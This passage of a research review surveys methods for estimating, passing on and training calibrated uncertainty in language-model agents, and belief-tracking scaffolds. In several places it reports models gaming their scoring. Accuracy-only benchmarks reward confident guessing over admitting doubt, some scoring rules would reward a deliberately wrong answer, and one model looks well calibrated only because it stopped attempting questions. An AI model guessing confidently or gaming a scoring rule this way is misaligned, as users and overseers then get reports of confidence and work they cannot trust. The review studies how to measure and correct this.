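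The simplest version of SAUP adds the two distances to get the weight. The main version uses a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that infers from the distances whether the run is on course, somewhat off course or far off course. To train it, researchers must label steps in example runs. Zhao and colleagues report that SAUP improves AUROC by up to 20% over earlier methods on three sets of questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Self-Correction for Coding Agents* adapts the method to software tasks, replacing the learned distances with signals from a model's public interface and with preset weights for different actions.

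UProp and SAUP each produce a number that a developer or a monitoring program can use to flag a run, but neither passes the alternatives to the next agent.

### Combining the doubts of several agents

UProp and SAUP treat a run as a single sequence of steps, but an agent may receive messages from several others at once. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, estimate the risk *r* that an agent's output is wrong with this formula:

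*r* = 1 − (1 − *u*) × Π<sub>p</sub>(1 − *a*<sub>p</sub>*r*<sub>p</sub>)

Here *u* is the risk that the agent makes a new mistake, *r*<sub>p</sub> is the risk that the message from sender *p* is wrong, and *a*<sub>p</sub> is how far the agent relied on that message. The agent reports *a*<sub>p</sub> after writing its output.

In one recorded case, four painters work three-eighths of a day, every day for three weeks, and the question is how many hours each one worked. The answer is 21 days of nine hours, or 189. Two agents wrongly divided this by four and got 47.25, with estimated risks of 0.2 and 0.3. A third agent got the right answer, with a risk of 0.05. A fourth agent had to combine their answers. It reported relying on the wrong ones at 0.9 each and on the right one at 0.3, and gave 47.25 with an uncertainty of only 0.10. The formula raises that to:

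1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.18) × (1 − 0.27) × (1 − 0.015) = 0.469

The formula works here, but it assumes that the senders' errors are independent and that one wrong message is enough to make the result wrong. If an agent with a risk of 0.1 received a single message with a risk of 0.2, and its reliance on that message was 0.9, its total risk would be 0.26. If two more agents sent the same answer with the same risk, the total would rise to 0.50. Agreement between independent sources should normally make an answer more likely to be right, so the formula can raise the estimated risk when it should fall.

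The formula still ranks answers well. Liu and colleagues tested it on MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams. Four copies of Qwen3-8B worked in sequence as a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver. The solver's stated uncertainty predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.600, and the formula raised this to 0.791. When the uncertainty came from token probabilities, the formula raised AUROC from 0.754 to 0.842. Across three models and three ways of connecting the agents, it improved AUROC on MedQA in all 18 comparisons, by between 1 and 19 percentage points. With the larger Qwen3-14B, it helped in five of six comparisons.

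Most of this improvement comes from including the earlier agents' uncertainty at all. In a simple chain like this one, setting every reliance value to 1 reduces the formula to multiplying the agents' confidences together. When the researchers did this, the figure fell only from 0.791 to 0.785. The reported reliance values were still informative. Across three sets of questions, when a sender was wrong, the receiver made the same error 5% of the time at the lowest reported reliance and 97% of the time at the highest.

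The formula also did better than UProp, which scored 0.650 on the same MedQA test and took 11.3 seconds per question. PropUQ-MAS took 1.3 seconds with token probabilities and 4.3 with stated uncertainty.

### Passing on the competing answers

A risk of 0.469 tells a receiver to be careful, but it doesn't contain the rejected answer of 189. LProp, a method that Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *LProp*, passes on the competing answers so that the receiver can change its mind. For each possible answer, the sender provides:

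- the answer itself
- a weight, which shows how strongly the sender's evidence supports it
- a compressed set of the activations the model produced when considering it

The receiver never sees the sender's original evidence. When new evidence arrives, LProp updates the weight of each answer *i*. In simplified form:

new weight<sub>i</sub> ∝ [(1 − α) × inherited weight<sub>i</sub> + α × new-evidence weight<sub>i</sub>] × e<sup>ρ<sub>i</sub></sup>

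The new-evidence weight is how strongly the new evidence alone supports an answer, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much that weight counts. A small trained network calculates the correction ρ<sub>i</sub> from the sender's activations and the new evidence. LProp then scales the weights so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the time zone starts with a weight of 0.7 and the test data with 0.3. New evidence alone would give them 0.4 and 0.6, and α is 0.5, so averaging gives 0.55 and 0.45. If the correction then doubles the second value to 0.90, rescaling the two to sum to 1 gives 0.38 and 0.62, and the receiver now favours the test data.

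In a recorded run on a multiple-choice statistics question, the sender gave answer D a weight of 0.92 and the correct answer, B, only 0.05. The receiver then saw another derivation, which multiplied the odds of B against D by about 63 and raised B's weight to 0.77. A further model checked that derivation, which roughly doubled the odds and raised B's weight to 0.87. Shi and colleagues picked this run afterwards as an illustration. It shows an agent giving up a confident mistake, but the receiver could see all four options in the question, so it would have known about B even if the sender had passed on only "D".

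### Results across eight settings

Shi and colleagues tested LProp with two open models on four sets of questions. They compared it with SAUP, UProp, TRACER and AUQ. TRACER emphasises the riskiest parts of a run. AUQ stores the agent's stated confidence and reasons, and prompts it to reconsider when confidence is low. The other three only estimate risk, so for those the researchers gave the agent one chance to reconsider its answer after seeing the estimate.

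The table compares LProp with the best of the four competing methods on each measure. The answer score is the percentage of correct answers, except on HotpotQA, where partly correct answers get partial credit.

| Questions and model | Answer score, LProp | Answer score, best rival | AUROC, LProp | AUROC, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, Qwen3-8B | 83.1 | 78.7 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| BoolQ, Mistral-7B | 80.1 | 71.9 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
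| StrategyQA, Qwen3-8B | 72.5 | 67.5 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| StrategyQA, Mistral-7B | 65.0 | 59.2 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| MMLU maths, Qwen3-8B | 89.5 | 89.2 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| MMLU maths, Mistral-7B | 58.9 | 46.8 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B | 52.5 | 51.3 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| HotpotQA, Mistral-7B | 40.2 | 29.0 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

LProp came first in every row, though its lead in answers on MMLU maths with Qwen3-8B was one question out of 314. It also processed the fewest tokens in every setting, averaging 61% fewer than AUQ and 71% fewer than UProp, because it doesn't generate extra runs or written reflections.

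Part of LProp's lead probably comes from training. Its network was trained on 512 to 4,096 labelled questions per setting, while the researchers trained the rival methods only if they required it. The researchers also trained a network of about the same size that received the sender's weights but not its activations. With Qwen3-8B, this network answered 81.9% of BoolQ questions and 69.6% of StrategyQA questions correctly, beating the best rival method on both.

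### Is a single score enough?

Shi and colleagues tested what the receiver needs by varying the contents of the handoff for Qwen3-8B and retraining the receiver for each version. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after all the evidence had arrived.

| What the sender passed on | BoolQ | StrategyQA | MMLU maths | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's answer, never revised | 70.9 | 65.2 | 89.5 | 47.9 |
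| Competing answers and weights | 78.1 | 66.7 | 89.8 | 47.3 |
| A text summary of its evidence | 82.5 | 73.3 | 90.8 | 49.6 |
| Answers, weights and activations | 84.0 | 75.2 | 91.4 | 51.4 |

Even with the full list of weights, which contains more information than a single score, the receiver did much worse on BoolQ and StrategyQA. The weights show how strongly the sender favoured an answer but not why, so the receiver can't tell whether new evidence contradicts the sender's reasons or repeats them.

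But the text summary, at most 128 tokens long, came within two percentage points of LProp on all four sets. This weakens the case that agents have to pass uncertainty to each other as activations. For the sales report, a sentence such as "the log shows UTC, but I have not examined the test data" might give the repairing agent most of what it needs.

How much an agent should pass on also depends on what the receiving agent has to decide. One well-calibrated score is enough for choosing between going ahead and running a standard test, but to choose between several tests, the receiver needs a list of the explanations that are still possible.

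### Question answering recast as handoffs

These experiments only loosely resemble long agent tasks. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Shi and colleagues cut each passage into three parts. The sender read the first part, and the receiver got the sender's message followed by the other two parts. For the maths questions, the sender passed on a view based on a draft solution, and the receiver then saw another solution and a check of it.

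In every case, the new evidence arrived on a fixed schedule, regardless of what the receiver believed. A working agent usually has to decide whether to look for evidence, and confidence laundering does the most harm when it leads the agent not to look. LProp's results show that a receiver can make good use of contrary evidence once it has it, but not whether the receiver would have looked for that evidence itself.

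LProp also can't recover an answer that the sender never considered. On HotpotQA the sender produced up to four candidate answers, and in the handoff experiment LProp corrected only 21 of 267 initial errors. This problem may be worse in debugging, because nobody gives the agent a list of possible causes. If the diagnosing agent considered only the time zone and the server's clock, reweighting those two causes wouldn't lead the repairing agent to the test data.

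Most of the tests used open models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, partly because the researchers needed access to the models' activations. LProp needs that access, so it can't run on models that developers reach only through a company's interface. Its trained parts are also fitted to one model's activations, so developers would have to refit them after switching models, and agents built on different models could not simply exchange activations. PropUQ-MAS can work with stated uncertainty alone, and Duan and colleagues ran UProp on GPT-4.1-Nano through OpenAI's interface. Of the handoffs in the table above, only the text summary could be used by any two agents.

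## Training models to report their confidence

An agent can pass on useful doubts only if it estimates its own reliability accurately. Developers could train for that accuracy directly, but most reinforcement learning scores only whether the final result is correct.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right expects 0.1 points from guessing and none from admitting doubt, so it should always guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting doubt. One of the nine is SWE-bench, where a software patch either passes the tests or fails. The tenth, WildBench, gives some credit, though possibly less than it gives a fair answer that contains false claims.

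Developers choose between models and training methods partly by their accuracy scores, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) think this keeps models guessing. Their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of the questions and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

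They also tested a simple remedy on four models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, compared its two answers, and declined to answer if it judged them inconsistent. The table gives results per 100 questions. The number of wrong answers is calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right, without remedy | Right, with remedy | Wrong, without remedy | Wrong, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
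| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The remedy removed more wrong answers than right ones for every model, but an accuracy leaderboard would reflect only the lost right answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *L* points and declining earns zero, then answering raises the expected score only when confidence exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9. When the prompt stated the rule, the models declined more often as the penalty rose, and the remedy improved their scores at every penalty. Without the remedy, however, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

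According to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's stated aim ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't specify how large the penalty for a wrong answer should be. Any penalty above zero fits that ranking, so a model that answers at 10% confidence could satisfy it as well as one that answers only when it is at least 99% confident.

The argument applies most directly to tests where a model must either answer or decline. An agent can answer and also state its doubts, for example by submitting a time-zone repair with a note that it has not ruled out bad test data. SWE-bench would not score the note. A reward for correct results gives the agent some reason to check its guesses, because checked repairs pass more often, but no reason to report accurately on the guesses it didn't check.

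### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence *q*, between 0 and 1, with each answer. With *y* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

The squared term is the answer's Brier score. If the model's true chance of being right is *p*, its average reward is:

*p* − [*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²] = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

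The last term is zero when *q* equals *p* and lowers the reward otherwise, so reporting *q* = *p* maximizes the average reward. A model that is right 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.36 if it reports 0.6, but only 0.20 if it reports 1. When *q* equals *p*, the average reward is *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model also does best by giving the answer it rates most likely to be right.

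The reward needs the correctness term because a model scored only on the squared gap could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. Some other scoring rules bring this problem back even when the reward includes correctness. For example, the logarithmic score puts no upper limit on the penalty for a confident error. Under it, a model that accurately reports a 50% chance of being right would average 0.5 for correctness minus a penalty of 0.69, or −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. Damani and colleagues show that if the penalty is bounded, as it is for the squared gap, the correctness term can always outweigh the gain from deliberately answering wrong.

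### Results on questions and maths

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with eight paragraphs. The researchers had removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so the model sometimes lacked the evidence it needed. They trained another copy on 15,000 maths problems. For comparison, they trained models on the same data with a reward for correctness alone.

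The table gives accuracy and calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by stated confidence.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, correctness reward | Accuracy, calibration reward | Calibration error, correctness reward | Calibration error, calibration reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 37 points | 3 points |
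| HotpotQA | Six other sets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 46 points | 21 points |
| Maths | Maths | 72.9% | 72.7% | 26 points | 10 points |
| Maths | Five other sets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 49 points | 25 points |

The calibration reward greatly reduced calibration error with little effect on accuracy. On HotpotQA, the trained model's Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.37 for the model trained for correctness alone. Much of this improvement probably came from learning the overall success rate, since stating that rate, 62.1%, for every answer would have given a score of 0.235. The model also learned something about individual answers, since its confidence separated correct from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.69, while the model trained for correctness alone was at chance.

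On unfamiliar questions, the model's stated confidence was still off by more than 20 points. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question, the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

The trained model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Asking the ordinary model for the same analysis reduced its calibration error only from 37 to 34 points. The model trained with the calibration reward had an error of 9 points even without the analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

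### Search results and error messages

Training a model to use tools can raise or lower its confidence in wrong answers. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, measured how confident Qwen2.5-3B was when it was wrong. On one set of factual questions, its average confidence rose from 88% without tools to 95% after training to use a search engine. On hard maths problems, it fell from 97% without tools to 87% after training to run code.

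Xuan and colleagues suggest that search makes a model too confident because it nearly always returns something, while faulty code often produces an error message. If they are right, the sales-report agent might become surer of its diagnosis by reading web pages about time zones, even though those pages, unlike running the failing test, could not show that the diagnosis was wrong. However, the experiment used different questions for each tool, so the type of question may explain part of the difference. Even with code, the model was far too confident in its wrong answers.

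They then trained three small models to answer questions using search. Accuracy was lower with Damani and colleagues' reward than with a correctness reward in eight of nine comparisons. The smallest model's accuracy on one set fell from 43% to 22%.

This may be because the calibration formula gives little reward for attempting hard questions. If a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly, a correctness reward gives it 0.2 on average for trying. The calibration reward gives it only 0.04 on average if it reports its confidence honestly, and zero for a worthless answer with zero confidence. Trying is still the best policy, but training may not find it when the difference is so small.

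Xuan and colleagues designed a reward that is at least 1 for a right answer and at most 0 for a wrong one. High confidence raises the reward for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong one. In all nine comparisons, accuracy was either higher than with the correctness reward or less than one point lower. Calibration error fell by 10 to 42 points but was still 11 to 33 points.

The new reward encourages honest confidence reports only if the bonus and penalty have equal weights. With equal weights, it is equivalent to Damani and colleagues' reward with less weight on confidence. If the bonus had twice the weight of the penalty, a model that was right 60% of the time would get the highest average reward by reporting 75% confidence.

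Training with the new reward also reduced calibration error in a model that ran code. The error fell from 15 to 6 points on a standard set of maths problems. It also fell on two much harder competition sets, but stayed above 50 points.

### What label should an intermediate conclusion get?

These rewards require a known correct answer. HotpotQA provides one for each question, but there is usually no answer key for checking an agent's guess about why a test failed. Oh and colleagues also found few agent benchmarks that label individual turns.

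Developers also have to decide what a step's confidence should mean. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* describes prompts that ask for two probabilities at every step, one that the step is correct and one that all the steps so far are correct. If the sales-report agent reasons soundly from a false diagnosis, the first probability should be high and the second low.

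Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to predict whether it would succeed at simulated household chores. The model attempted each task six times and stated at every step how likely it was to complete the task. The reward compared each estimate with the outcome of the run, which made scoring easier because nobody had to label individual steps.

Training with four versions of the reward reduced the agent's calibration error from 42 percentage points to between 5 and 12, while the agent still completed about 20% of tasks. Again, much of the gain came from learning the overall success rate. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful runs, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that reported 5.7% confidence at every step would have had a Brier score of 0.054 (lower is better), and the trained agents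 scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

The agents also became better at recognising which tasks they would fail. AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. But Hathidara found no significant improvement when comparing successful and failed runs of the same task. In a second text-based environment, training did help the agents distinguish such runs early on, but the gain disappeared over the full run.

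Training like this might teach the sales-report agent that date bugs are difficult, but it would be less useful for telling whether the diagnosis in a given run is right.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, produced labels for points within a single solution:

1. They cut off a model's reasoning on a maths problem at set points.
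2. At each point, they made the model answer immediately, several times, and recorded the share of right answers.
3. A probe learned to predict that share from the model's activations.
4. The model earned a reward for a correct final answer, plus a bonus if the probe gave higher readings at points where most forced answers were right than at points where most were wrong.

On maths, the probe's calibration error was 9 points after this training and 13 after training for correctness alone. The model trained with Damani and colleagues' reward was tested on the confidence it stated in words, not with a probe. Its error was 19 points on maths and 56 on graduate-level science questions, which makes their method look much worse than it did in their own tests. A probe on the model before any of this training was off by only 10 points on maths, so most of the advantage seems to come from using a probe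 instead of asking the model. A probe reading enters the agent's notes only if the scaffold puts it there.

Other researchers get labels by letting the model continue from each step many times. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) describes a procedure that labels a step for rejection once the success rate of these continuations has dropped by a set fraction of its starting value. If the model solves a problem 60% of the time from the beginning and the fraction is one half, the procedure labels the first step from which the model succeeds less than 30% of the time. It takes more samples in close cases and leaves out any that remain unclear.

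*CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state their confidence before and after reasoning, using the success rate over several attempts at the same problem. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the calibration reward to confidence in the reasoning as well as the answer. Both methods still require knowing whether the final answer is correct.

*SELAUR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses only the outcome of the run and the model's own token probabilities. When a run fails, each step receives a small reward that rises with the model's uncertainty about the words it wrote. Uncertain failures are therefore rewarded more than confident ones, which is meant to encourage the agent to explore alternatives.

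Qwen2.5-7B completed 96.9% of household chores when trained with SELAUR, compared with 94.5% with the best rival training method. In simulated shopping, SELAUR raised the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 67.6% to 76.6%. These gains in task success don't show that the agent's confidence became more accurate. The agent also never has to state its confidence, so it gets no practice in reporting doubt during training.

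None of these labels records whether an intermediate conclusion was true. Suppose the sales-report agent wrongly blames the time zone, tests the idea, rejects it and then repairs the test data. Because the run succeeds, a label based on the outcome would count in favour of the step with the false diagnosis. If the agent had instead diagnosed the problem correctly but later broken something else, the label would count against the correct diagnosis.

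Developers could get more direct labels by having the agent predict the result of a check before running it. The agent might say there is a 70% chance that the test will pass under the correct time zone, and developers would score that prediction against the result. But this gives no labels for the conclusions an agent never checks, which are the ones most likely to cause trouble.

### Does training in confidence change what agents do?

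In theory, a calibration reward also gives an agent a reason to check its work. Suppose the agent has a 70% chance of being right and can run a test to find out whether it is, but has no time to fix a mistake. Without the test, it should report 0.7, and its average reward is 0.49. With the test, it can report 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, which raises the average to 0.70. With a reward for correctness alone, the average would be 0.70 either way.

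Damani and colleagues' models had no tools for checking their answers. Xuan and colleagues' agents could search again when unsure, but the researchers reported the agents' accuracy and confidence, not whether they checked more often. Learning to report doubt may also be separate from learning to act on it. The small model that Aggarwal trained to hold back from forecasting became worse at stating its confidence, and training a model to state its confidence could likewise make it worse at holding back.

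The scaffold can use an agent's confidence even if the agent doesn't. Damani and colleagues had a model answer each question several times and weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence, which gave better results than a majority vote. Hathidara looked at the tenth of early steps with the highest confidence in household tasks. Before training, 49% of these steps came from successful runs, compared with 56% to 66% after training. Within that tenth, higher confidence did not reliably mean a higher success rate, so Hathidara advises treating all high-confidence steps alike.

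A forecast of failure also isn't enough for the agent to choose its next action. Lin and colleagues argue that it is more useful to estimate how much a different action at this step would change the outcome. If the sales-report agent has a 20% chance of success, that chance might stay the same whatever it does, or opening the test data might raise it to 80%.

### The cost of too much doubt

An agent that reports every doubt may interrupt the user constantly or spend its time on unnecessary checks. Caution can also reduce the number of right answers, and the remedy that Kalai and colleagues tested shows that this tradeoff can vary between models. With the remedy, Gemini 3 Pro gave 10 fewer right answers and 19 fewer wrong ones. If declining to answer counts as neither good nor harmful, this is worthwhile only when a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does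 good. GPT-5 gave 7 fewer right answers and 30 fewer wrong ones, so the remedy would be worthwhile even if a wrong answer did only a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good.

A model's calibration can also look good because it has stopped attempting the questions. The small search model whose accuracy fell from 43% to 22% had a calibration error of 9 points and an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 53 points and 0.60 after ordinary training. A developer who looked only at these two measures would have chosen the model that answered about half as many questions correctly.

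## Scaffolds that keep beliefs open to revision

Even a well-calibrated agent will sometimes build on a conclusion that turns out to be false. It then has to find everything it built on that conclusion, which a confidence score doesn't help it do. A scaffold can help by keeping a belief state, an explicit record of what the agent thinks is true and how strongly the evidence supports it.

### Beliefs that carry their reasons

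The basic idea is much older than language models. *A Truth Maintenance System* (Jon Doyle, 1979) describes a program that stores each belief together with the reasons for it. The program keeps a belief as long as at least one of its reasons holds. When it withdraws a belief, it also withdraws every belief that depended on it and has no other support.

Suppose the sales-report agent keeps a record like this. The agent concludes that the server's time-zone setting made the test fail, then draws three more conclusions. When it corrects the time zone, the test still fails with the same wrong date.

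| Later conclusion | Recorded reasons | After the diagnosis fails |
|---|---|---|
| The scheduler's settings file needs editing | The diagnosis | Withdrawn |
| The payroll export, which uses the same setting, has wrong dates | The diagnosis | Withdrawn |
| Last month's sales reports have wrong dates | The diagnosis; the agent opened the reports and saw the dates | Kept |

An agent with only a summary that listed all four conclusions as facts would have to work out which ones to drop. Labelled fields can keep the word "unverified" in a summary, and pruning can remove entries without a source, but neither method records which conclusions depend on which.

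Withdrawing a belief also doesn't undo what the agent did because of it. If the agent had already edited the settings file, it would have to read the file back and reverse the edit.

Doyle's method works only if the recorded reasons are right and something detects the contradiction. It also does not represent degrees of belief. Recent systems use a language model for much of this work, and most add a measure of confidence.

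### Blocking commitments that are hard to undo

DeepRewind, which Abaskohi and colleagues built for research agents, closely resembles Doyle's program. It keeps a graph of sources, evidence, claims, hypotheses, assumptions, plans and draft passages, with links such as "supports", "contradicts" and "depends on". The model that predicts changes to the graph can add or change claims and plans, but it can't create or rewrite sources and evidence.

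Before the agent accepts a claim, GPT-4o predicts how the graph would change. The software then gives the commitment three scores between 0 and 1:

- how much it would narrow the range of competing hypotheses
- what share of the evidence about the claim contradicts it
- how much later work the agent would have to withdraw or redo if the claim failed

The software calculates the risk by multiplying the average of these scores by the estimated chance that later research will not expose a contradiction. It blocks the commitment if the risk is above 0.35. With scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6, the average is 0.57. If later research has a 50% chance of exposing a contradiction, the risk is 0.28 and the agent may go ahead. If the chance is only 20%, the risk is 0.45, and the agent has to gather more evidence, keep its options open or reword the claim.

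This calculation depends more on how serious a mistake would be than on how likely it is. A claim with one weak source can pass if nothing contradicts it and little depends on it. This is often reasonable, since an agent can skip a check when a mistake would do little harm. A separate rule blocks claims with substantial and nearly balanced evidence on both sides.

The software withdraws a claim the agent has accepted if a reliable source strongly contradicts it and its calculated support falls below 50%. It then marks plans and drafts that depend on the claim as out of date, but keeps any finding that has its own support. This step needs no further model calls.

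DeepRewind raised the share of expected findings in the final reports by an average of 3.6 percentage points across four models and two sets of research tasks. It also made the GPT-4o agent less likely to adopt a planted position without independent support. The agent did so in 28% of runs, down from 56%, when the planted evidence supported the proposition, and in 24%, down from 62%, when the evidence contradicted it.

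### How much evidence a rule needs

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) deals with beliefs about how an environment works, which an agent can reuse in many tasks. Each belief has the form "under condition C, action A produces result Y", so the agent can test it. The software only ever adds to its record of evidence, so a user can trace each change in a belief's status to the observations that caused it.

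The software can use a new hypothesis to choose experiments but not to make plans. To become a rule, the hypothesis normally needs supporting results from at least two different objects in at least two separate tasks. At least one of these results must come from a situation the hypothesis did not influence. After a counterexample, the software narrows the rule to the cases the remaining evidence supports. If too little support is left, the rule loses its status but can regain it later. The software retires a rule when repeated counterexamples leave it with no support.

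Other safeguards keep agents from overrating weak evidence. All the readings from one experiment count as one test, and a success that came from following a rule doesn't count as new support for that rule. The software can also keep rival hypotheses, much as LProp passes on competing answers. A result that all the hypotheses predicted doesn't count as support for any of them.

In one household task, an agent had to cool a mug. EvoBelief had learned from experience with bread and lettuce that cooling works only if the agent is holding the object and standing at the open fridge. The agent walked to the fridge and finished in ten decisions. A version without learned rules tried to cool the mug from across the kitchen, got the response "Nothing happens", and hadn't finished when it reached the 50-decision limit.

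On 134 household tasks, learned rules raised the success rate from 43% to 66% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 45% to 76% with GPT-5.4. The gains shrank to 11 and 22 percentage points when agents with and without the rules could also look up what had happened in earlier tasks. With that memory and GPT-5.4, EvoBelief succeeded on 77% of tasks and a rival system, WorldEvolver, on 72%.

A second experiment tested whether the agent would give up a rule that was no longer true. In a grid game, a blue key opened a door for the first 20 rounds, and then, without warning, only a green key did. In one variant of the game, EvoBelief solved 78% of rounds before the switch and 82% after it, while the version without learned rules solved almost none. When the blue key stopped working, EvoBelief dropped the old rule, experimented again and established a new one.

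Two successful tests are weak evidence for a rule, because a false rule with a 50% chance of passing each test would pass both 25% of the time. This matters less in games where the same action always has the same effect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that environments with random effects would need statistical tests.

A bigger difficulty for the sales-report agent is that it may have to explain a particular failure only once. For tasks that consist of one long run, EvoBelief instead requires a single test with a prediction fixed in advance. The sales-report agent could also run such a test.

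### Seven degrees of certainty

*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses two language models. After each observation, the first writes a list of short claims about the environment and labels each as confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. The second reads only the goal, this list and the latest observation, then chooses an action. The text it reads therefore stays about the same length however long the task is.

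The first model is supposed to relabel a claim "confirmed" if an observation confirms it, and replace the claim if an observation contradicts it. The list doesn't show which claims depend on which, so the model has to infer when a change to one claim affects another.

Agent-BRACE trains both models on text adventure games in which the agent explores rooms and finds objects. Averaged over three types of game, its agents based on Qwen2.5-3B succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the best rival method. With Qwen3-4B, the figures were 79.3% and 74.0%. But in cooking games, the Qwen3-4B agent succeeded less often than a model trained to choose actions directly (69.0% versus 75.5%).

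The labels tended to understate how often the claims were true. Claims labelled "confirmed" were true at least 95% of the time, but 84% of claims labelled "possible" were also true, as were 68% of those labelled "unknown" early on. The Brier score improved from 0.40 at the start of a game to 0.28 by step 14. The paper describes this as better than the 0.25 from assigning every claim a probability of 50%, but it is worse.

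The scoring makes the labels look worse than they are because it treats "unknown" as a 0% probability that the claim is true. For claims that are true 68% of the time, this gives a Brier score of 0.68, whereas treating "unknown" as 50% would give 0.25. Training may also have caused some of the underconfidence, since it rewarded the model for using all seven labels equally often, whatever the evidence.

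### Noticing that the agent is stuck

An agent can have a consistent set of beliefs and still make no progress. *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls this belief trapping and describes PoS (Progression of States), a system that tries to detect it.

PoS records the relevant objects, their current states and the relations between them, with a source and a confidence for each state and relation. It also lists the agent's open questions and unmet goals. After every action, the agent proposes an update, and the same model, acting as the Belief Sentinel, checks it for contradictions and unsupported claims. The Sentinel can object, as the external observer Nexus does, but the agent decides whether to revise the update.

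The software then calculates a health score from the last eight updates:

health = 1 − persistence × max(stagnation, recurrence)

Persistence is the share of open items that stayed open throughout. Stagnation is the share of updates that brought no progress, and recurrence measures how often the record returned to an earlier state. The software calculates the score separately for questions and goals and uses the lower result. A score of 0.25 or less means the agent is trapped. If every item stays open and the record never returns to an earlier state, the score falls this low when at least six of the eight updates bring no progress.

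PoS responds according to the type of trap. If the record isn't changing, it prompts the agent to stop repeating the ineffective action. If the agent is stuck in a cycle, PoS prompts it to break the cycle. If the record is changing but the open item is no closer to being resolved, PoS directs the agent back to that item.

In one case, an agent had to find out why a company's inventory service was slow. The service might have been waiting for a database or slowed by its own processing. The agent kept searching logs that could not distinguish between these explanations. At step 22, PoS detected a trap and prompted the agent to look for evidence that could. After three more unhelpful actions, the agent checked processor activity, which supported the explanation that the service's own processing was slow, and submitted the correct diagnosis at step 27.

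The table shows success rates with Qwen3.7-Plus.

| Tasks | Full history | Best rival | PoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores | 62.7% | 72.4% | 88.8% |
| Office and data tasks | 43.6% | 52.6% | 56.4% |
| Diagnosing software failures | 24.3% | 28.2% | 38.8% |
| Medical diagnosis | 38.9% | 41.9% | 45.0% |

PoS also came first on all four sets with two other models, but it had less room to improve results where the model already did well. GLM-5.3, for example, completed 93.3% of the chores using its full history and 97.0% with PoS.

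### Reflecting before acting

A scaffold can also make use of doubt without keeping a detailed record of the environment. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, describe AUQ, one of the methods that LProp outperformed on question answering. It works as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action, states its confidence and explains its doubts.
2. If its confidence reaches a threshold, 0.85 by default, it acts.
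3. If not, the scaffold tells the model to address those doubts and generates three revised proposals. It chooses the action with the highest total confidence across them.
4. The agent's memory keeps the action together with its confidence and explanation.

AUQ has no procedure for withdrawing an earlier conclusion, so the agent can only take the recorded doubts into account in later steps. The researchers tested the memory and the reflection separately on 140 household chores and 140 simulated shopping tasks.

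| Method | Chores | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Confidence kept in memory | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| Reflection at every step, without confidence | 66.4% | 33.4% |
| Vote among six samples at every step | 69.5% | 37.1% |
| Reflection when confidence is low | 72.9% | 38.6% |
| Memory and reflection together | 74.3% | 42.9% |

The agent that kept the doubts in memory solved only three more chores than the ordinary agent, although doing so made its confidence estimates considerably more accurate. Most of the gain came from reflecting before acting.

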